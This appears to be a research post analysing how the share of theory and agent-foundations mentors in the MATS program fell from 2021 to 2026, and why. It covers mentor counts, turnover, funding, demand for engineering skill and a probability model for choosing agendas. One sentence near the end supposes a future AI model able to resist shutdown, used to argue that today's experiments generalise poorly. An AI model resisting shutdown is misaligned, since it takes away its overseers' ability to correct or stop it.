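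The comparison would be rough because some of the 36 joined empirical streams, streams had already ranked the people with offers higher, and some people on the waiting list may have found other mentors. The groups are also small. If 70% of those with offers and 50% of those on the waiting list were still doing theory, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points. MATS would need to combine several cohorts to be confident of an effect that size, so it should start keeping these records now.

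## Theory's share of MATS mentors since 2021 and why it changed

Mentors who work on formal theories of agents made up about a quarter of MATS's mentors in Winter 2022-23. Most later cohorts seem to have had only one or two such mentors, while the program has grown to 100 mentors. Their number fell mostly between two consecutive cohorts, before the program grew, and growth then reduced their share much further.

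### Mentors by cohort

MATS doesn't publish a running count of theory mentors, so the table classifies each named mentor individually. The early lists come from Kidd and colleagues for Summer 2022, *SERI MATS Program* for Winter 2022-23, the Alignment Forum call for Summer 2023 (updated for one later change), and Rocket and colleagues for Winter 2023-24. The narrow count covers streams on formal theories of agents, abstraction or learning agents, and the broad count adds all other mainly conceptual or mathematical streams.

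| Cohort | Mentors | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot | 1 | 0 | 1 (100%): Hubinger |
| Summer 2022 | 6 announced | 1 (17%): Wentworth | 3 (50%): also Armstrong, Hubinger |
| Winter 2022-23 | 17 | 4 (24%): Critch, Kosoy, Soares, Wentworth | 10 (59%): also Armstrong, Clifton, Gorman, Hebbar, Hubinger, Krakovna |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 1 (7%): Wentworth | 5 (33%): also Clifton, Hebbar, Hubinger, Krakovna |
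| Winter 2023-24 | 23 named | 1 (4%): Kosoy | 7 (30%): also Clifton, Dalrymple, Hoogland, Hubinger, Murfet, Oesterheld |
| Summer 2024 | 40 | At least 1 (3%): Benson-Tilsen | At least 3 (8%): also DiGiovanni, Schroeder de Witt |
| Winter 2024-25 | 38 | 0 or 1 (0–3%): possibly Cohen | About 6 (16%) if the whole agency track counts |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | Over 50 | 2 (under 4%): Ngo, Richardson | At least 3 (about 6%): also a mentor on AI welfare |
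| Summer 2026 | 100 announced | At least 1 (1%): Demski | At least 2 (2%): also ARC |
| Autumn 2026 | – | At least 1: Demski | At least 4 streams |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The broad count includes Evan Hubinger until Summer 2024, when MATS listed him under Evaluations. He had probably moved towards experiments before then, so the broad shares for 2023 may be too high.

Vivek Hebbar is harder to classify. He ran a stream with Nate Soares in Winter 2022-23, but their team began with informal questions about how alignment proposals would fail, so he appears only in the broad count. Adding him to the narrow count would raise it to 5 of 17 (29%) that winter and 2 of 15 (13%) the following summer.

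Mentors in cooperative AI also appear only in the broad count. Much of their mathematics is game theory, which is arguably a formal theory of agents. Adding Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld to the narrow count would make the narrow share 29% in Winter 2022-23 and 13% in each of the next two cohorts, which is still a fall of more than half.

The two counts differ over mentors like David "davidad" Dalrymple. His stream was clearly mathematical, and he asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. But the stream seems to have been about proving that AI systems are safe, so he is not in the narrow count.

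The later rows are less complete. In May 2024 MATS listed 24 mentors for a summer cohort that eventually had 40 mentors, and it had no track for agent foundations. Using that list would give a narrow count of zero and miss Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who supervised Paul Rapoport's work on natural latents. Other unlisted mentors could also be theorists.

MATS named six agency mentors for Winter 2024-25: Alex Turner, Alex Cloud, Andi Peng, Andreea Bobu, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Michael Cohen. It did not describe any of them as working on agent foundations. Cohen is the most likely to belong in the narrow count because he has published theory about idealised learning agents. Turner and Cloud probably don't belong in even the broad count, because they had recently worked with MATS scholars on gradient routing, an experimental method for confining what a neural network learns to chosen parts of the network.

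The Winter 2026 figures come from a critic of the program, who looked at the five agency mentors in the latest cohort at the time, probably Winter 2026. The critic thought two worked on current AI agents, one on consciousness and welfare, and only Richard Ngo and a mentor called Richardson on the principles of agency. The critic counted six mentors working on those principles in Winter 2022-23, including Hebbar, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman but not Andrew Critch. By that standard, theory's share of mentors fell from 35% to under 4%.

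### Which mentors took scholars

An announced mentor may withdraw or find no suitable applicants. For Winter 2022-23, there is evidence that three of the four mentors in the narrow count had scholars. Rohan described John Wentworth's training, Gergely Szucs worked with Vanessa Kosoy, and Thomas Larsen was in Soares's stream. There is no similar evidence for Critch.

The list changed after the announcement. Lee Sharkey was not among the 17 announced mentors, but MATS later included him among those returning from that winter. MATS gives 17 as the cohort's total. If that is the number who took part, at least one announced mentor must have dropped out. If Critch dropped out, the narrow share was 3 of 17, or 18%.

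The other early lists changed too. MATS now says it had seven mentors in Summer 2022 but does not name them, so the seventh could change either count. In Summer 2023, Claudia Shi joined, and Daniel Kokotajlo did not take part despite being on the announced list. MATS reported that one mentor that summer accepted nobody because no applicant met their standard. It also reported projects in agent foundations, so at least one theorist had scholars.

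For Winter 2023-24, MATS lists *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, by the scholar Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy. The paper addresses a difficulty in learning environments that behave like automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. Existing learning algorithms take longer when there are more states, and a simple rule can need a huge number of them. Suppose a machine reads a string of zeros and ones and must report whether the 20th symbol from the end is a one. It has to remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or just over a million.

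Cataltepe and Kosoy defined a language for building such machines out of parts, so that a machine's complexity better reflects the length of its description. They then proved that, under certain conditions, the machines run in polynomial time, so their running time does not grow exponentially. This work is formal theory about learning agents, and it confirms that Kosoy had at least one scholar in the narrow sense.

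The same list includes two papers with Victoria Krakovna, who had mentored the previous summer but was not among that winter's 23 named mentors. A cohort's list of papers is therefore only a rough guide to its mentors.

### How the definition changes the result

From Winter 2022-23 to Winter 2023-24, the narrow share fell from 24% (four mentors) to 4% (one), and the broad share fell from 59% (ten) to 30% (seven).

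The broad count held up better because Dalrymple, Oesterheld, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet joined. Theory at MATS was shrinking, and its subject was changing. A mathematician could still find a mentor in Winter 2023-24, but was much more likely to study neural networks, verification or cooperation than the nature of agency.

MATS's own categories give a different share. According to MATS, the agency track had 6 of 38 mentors (16%) and 10 of 77 scholars (13%) in Winter 2024-25. Equating "agency" with agent foundations would greatly overstate the latter's share of the cohort. The total also depended on how MATS classified individual mentors. It had listed Turner under Interpretability the previous summer, and leaving him there would have reduced agency to 5 of 38 mentors (13%).

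For Autumn 2026, MATS published eight stream descriptions in the Theory track, including ARC's twice. Only Abram Demski's was labeled "agent foundations", and the track is itself a small part of the program. MATS's *Stream overview*, a partial directory, has 23 labels, of which two (9%) are Theory and nine are Empirical. That 9% is a very rough estimate of theory's share, because MATS describes the directory as covering Winter 2026 but it includes tracks that MATS only added for the autumn.

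Counting streams also gives a different result from counting mentors. Demski's stream is one of the seven that MATS describes on its Summer 2026 page, or 14%, but Demski is only 1% of the announced mentors. The percentages differ because the empirical megastream counts as one stream but has many mentors. Counting scholars would be a better way to measure how much of MATS's effort goes into theory, but MATS has not published enough figures to do this for most cohorts.

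Published papers can't replace mentor counts as a measure of theory's share. MATS lists eight papers for Winter 2022-23, and only the one on scoring rules, by Johannes Treutlein and his coauthors, is mainly mathematical. None of the eight has an author among the four mentors in the narrow count. Yet more than half of that winter's mentors were in the broad count, so either the theory streams produced few papers or much of their work appeared as forum posts, which the list mostly leaves out.

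### The fall in number and the fall in share

Between Winter 2022-23 and Summer 2023, the narrow count of theory mentors fell from four to one, while the total number of mentors fell from 17 to 15. Growth in empirical mentors cannot explain the drop in theory's share, because that share would have risen to 27% if all four theorists had stayed in a cohort of 15.

Since then, the known narrow count of theory mentors has stayed between zero and two, with no clear trend, and growth in the total number of mentors has affected theory's share much more. A single theorist made up 7% of the mentors in Summer 2023 and would make up 1% in Summer 2026.

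Theory's share of mentors fell from 24% (4 of 17) in Winter 2022-23 to 4% (2 of 50, taking 50 as the total) in Winter 2026, both because the program grew and because it had fewer theorists. The total number of mentors grew by a factor of 2.9, while the number of theorists halved. Growth alone would have cut the share to 8%, and the loss of two theorists alone would have cut it to 12%.

A funder who cares about the total amount of agent-foundations research should mostly ignore the part of the fall in theory's share that is due to the program's growth, because adding an interpretability mentor doesn't take anything away from Demski's scholars. Growth matters if theorists and other mentors compete for a fixed number of places, or if theory scholars have hardly anyone in their cohort to talk to.

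The move to three cohorts a year, announced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, makes it easier for the number of theory mentors to rise while their share falls. One narrow mentor in each cohort would mean three mentor places a year, compared with two in 2023-24, when Kosoy and then Benson-Tilsen took part. The new biosecurity and founding tracks will lower theory's share even if theory keeps all its places.

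### Departures without replacements

Nine of the 17 mentors announced for Winter 2022-23 returned the following summer. They included only one of the four theorists, Wentworth, but eight of the other 13 mentors. With so few mentors, this difference could be due to chance. If returning had nothing to do with a mentor's field, there would still be about a 24% chance that at most one of the four theorists returned.

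The new mentors are better evidence of a change. MATS added five in Summer 2023 and 16 in Winter 2023-24, and none of the 21 belongs in the narrow count. If each had been as likely to be a theorist as a Winter 2022-23 mentor was, there would have been about five theorists among them, and the chance of getting none would have been under 1%. High turnover is normal at MATS, but it was unusual that no theorists replaced those who left.

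MATS doesn't seem to have rejected many theorists in 2023. After the Summer 2023 cohort, one of its organisers wrote that only about two people had expressed interest in mentoring and not been accepted. MATS could therefore have turned away at most two of the three missing theorists, and quite possibly none. It is more likely that too few theorists were willing to mentor that summer. This explanation is weaker for Winter 2024-25, when 87 people applied to mentor and MATS rejected more than half.

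The organiser accepted that MATS could perhaps do better at finding mentors. A broad call mostly reaches people who already think the program is for them. A theorist who saw mostly experimentalists on the mentor list might not have replied, and so would not appear among the rejections.

The departures had different causes. Soares had never wanted to give his team much personal attention, and MIRI then turned towards policy. When MIRI returned to MATS in Winter 2024-25, its listed mentor, Lisa Thiergart, was in the governance track. In a comment on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Ryan Kidd wrote that he would have liked MIRI's earlier research to continue, but was also excited about its work on technical governance.

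Kosoy missed Summer 2023, came back that winter and later looked for scholars through other programs. Wentworth does not appear on the mentor lists after Summer 2023, although Rocket and colleagues thanked him and David Lorell in their acknowledgements the following winter. Hubinger, who had started MATS's theory program, never left, but he no longer counted as a theorist after he moved to evaluations.

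The field is so small that three departures can remove most of its mentors at once. MATS could lose three interpretability mentors and still have several others, some of whom it trained. The agent-foundations streams have not produced mentors in comparable numbers. Hoogland is the clearest example of a scholar from an early conceptual stream who later mentored in theory, and he works on singular learning theory rather than agent foundations.

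### MATS's portfolio policy

MATS originally supported theory as part of a wider argument for variety. In 2022, Kidd and colleagues wanted to back many agendas to "decorrelate failure". For example, if ten agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they all depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%.

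By late 2023 the emphasis had changed. An organiser wrote that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment". Prosaic alignment research assumes that advanced AI will resemble today's machine-learning systems. MATS supported other agendas mainly for their "exploration value" (they might help bring about a new paradigm) and as a hedge in case prosaic research failed.

This policy fits the table well. A program that treats theory as a hedge may want one or two theorists however large it becomes, while one that treats it as a core subject would add more as it grew. Rocket and colleagues explained that another mentor's value depends on who is already in the cohort. The first agent-foundations mentor adds a new direction, but a fourth may add much less.

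MATS can also change the mix when it wants to. It largely left governance out before 2024, then listed two governance mentors for Summer 2024 and had six in Winter 2024-25. After Winter 2023-24, MATS decided to reduce interpretability, and a year later the field had only 18% of the mentors. One former participant, who had worried about the earlier concentration, said this change improved their opinion of MATS.

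MATS announced no similar effort to rebuild agent foundations. By 2024, it had at least decided not to prioritize recruiting more theorists. This doesn't mean it wanted fewer, because governance may have had more qualified people to recruit.

The creation of a Theory track is some evidence of renewed interest, but MATS defines the track so broadly that it could have no agent-foundations mentors.

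### Funders' preferences

The organiser also wrote in 2023 that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors. MATS largely agreed with its funders' priorities, but it wanted more varied funding to support additional speculative research, and asked for introductions to large funders. This is direct evidence that MATS lacked willing funders for some speculative work, though the organiser could equally have meant unusual agendas other than agent foundations.

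Funders could influence the mix of mentors without vetoing anyone. Rocket and colleagues explained that the number of scholars MATS could afford depended partly on how much funders liked that cohort's mentors. Suppose a funder would pay for 60 scholars with one list of mentors but only 56 if a theorist replaced an experimentalist. Choosing the theorist would mean four fewer scholars, some of them in other streams. MATS was short of money in Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24, so even a mild preference among funders could have affected which mentors it chose.

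In 2024 MATS had money from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute, Craig Falls and donors on the funding platform Manifund. The narrow count still did not recover in Winter 2024-25. Either the additional donors had similar priorities, their money was too little to change the mix, or funding was not the main obstacle. Kosoy failed to fund her own programme in 2025, which suggests that money for theory was also hard to find outside MATS.

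A donor could test this explanation cheaply by offering to fund a few places reserved for agent foundations. If suitable mentors then applied and MATS accepted them, that would show funding had been a constraint. If the places stayed empty, that would show the shortage of mentors mattered more.

### Advisors and engineering skill

The advisory board cannot have caused the original decline, because it first chose mentors for Winter 2024-25, more than a year later. It may have kept the number low, since only one of its 12 members worked on agent foundations. But the agency track's acceptance rate was close to the average, so there is little evidence that the board did this.

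Demand for machine-learning skill is a stronger candidate explanation, although the change itself partly caused that demand. For Winter 2023-24, MATS hired a company to test the programming skills of applicants to empirical streams. Among accepted scholars, 40% earned a perfect score, compared with 15% of all applicants. An organiser later wrote that more and more mentors cared mainly about whether scholars could do research, usually in machine learning, and less about whether they understood AI safety strategy. He thought this was a good thing.

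The preference for engineering skill follows from having more empirical mentors, and it could worsen theory's position over time. Scholars whom mentors choose for that skill will mostly become empirical researchers, and some will return as mentors. Cloud, for example, worked with Turner as a scholar and was a mentor himself by Winter 2024-25. Theory has had few scholars who could return as mentors, so a small difference in one cohort can grow over several.

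One defender of the trend argued that the field needs people who can build things, because senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can test and experiments need increasingly complicated infrastructure. A critic replied that senior researchers had long had more ideas than time, citing a list of project ideas Hubinger had published more than three years earlier. Another asked what "good" meant, since the field still seemed to lack ideas likely to solve alignment.

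The critics have a point about the word "good". A mentor may have 20 experiments worth running and still not know whether any of them bears on the hardest problem. A scholar who can run them quickly is useful, but so is one who can show that most of them don't matter.

Demand could also shift back toward theory. The organiser thought mentors might value strategic understanding more as AI takes over some experimental work, and that better AI agents might make theoretical ideas easier to test. A theorist who can't program well could then rely on an AI system for the experiments. More people could do theory as a result, but they would still need mentors willing to supervise it.

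### How much theory MATS should support

MATS argues for concentrating on experiments because projects that often "touch reality" usually have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. An experiment can show within days that an idea is wrong, whereas a theorist may spend months on definitions that turn out not to matter, as Soares's team did. A ten-week program leaves little time to recover from that.

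A critic of the Summer 2023 cohort worried that MATS was favouring projects with clear results over speculative and neglected ones. About a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. When asked, the critic suggested cutting these shares by half or more, especially for evaluations, which would have reduced their total from 53% of projects to about 27% or less. MATS's organiser did not think the program had focused too much on such projects, and pointed out that it had still supported agent foundations, cooperative AI and several newer agendas.

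One mentor with theoretical interests had a similar impression of a more recent cohort. At its poster session, he thought most projects were fairly shallow, although he accepted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. He also thought scholars had a career incentive to produce something others could easily recognise, even if their mentor wanted them to spend the time thinking. If he is right, adding theory mentors would not be enough unless employers and grantmakers also learned to value what those mentors' scholars produce.

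The best argument for theory, which MATS makes for its 2026 Theory track, is that today's experiments may not settle questions about much more capable systems. For example, if a current model isn't capable of resisting shutdown effectively, testing whether it resists provides poor evidence about a later model that is.

Theory has a similar weakness, because a theorem about ideal agents may not apply to the systems that companies build. An experiment at least studies a real system. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether it is easier to generalize from present systems to future ones or from ideal agents to real ones.

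MATS's statements from 2023 and 2026 are compatible. Experiments could be the best use of most places while theory remains worth supporting because it might succeed where experiments fail. It is harder to say how many places that possibility justifies giving to theory, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that today's AI is similar enough to future systems for empirical research to work. If so, each empirical agenda has a 20% chance of success; otherwise, they all fail. Each theory agenda has a 5% chance either way. A program chooses ten agendas and needs at least one to succeed.

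| Theory agendas out of ten | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 54.9% |
| 5 | 53.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

An empirical agenda has a 12% chance of success overall (60% of 20%), more than twice that of a theory agenda. But the best mix here still includes three theory agendas, because they can succeed when all the others fail. The gain is small and disappears under assumptions less favourable to theory. If today's AI has a 90% chance of being similar enough and each theory agenda has a 1% chance of success, replacing one of ten empirical agendas with theory lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds from about 80% to 78%.

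The size of the program also matters. With 50 agendas and the original assumptions, two theory agendas give a 64% chance of at least one success, and ten give 76%. With so many empirical agendas, losing a few makes almost no difference, whereas each new theory agenda still helps if empirical research fails. Even under the less favourable assumptions, having ten theory agendas out of 50 raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 91%.

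MATS's 2022 argument for variety is therefore a reason to add theorists as the program grows, yet their share fell. But the model assumes that the agendas are different and that one success is enough. Ten mentors working on versions of the same theory would add much less, and empirical research may reduce risk through many small improvements, which the model ignores.

It also assumes that there are enough theorists. The table's narrow count includes only eight people across all cohorts, or nine with Cohen. Returning to a 24% share in a cohort of 100 mentors would take 24 theorists, about three times as many as MATS is known to have ever had. Returning to four in each cohort is much more realistic, and a funder could start by asking which of the eight would mentor again and what they would need.
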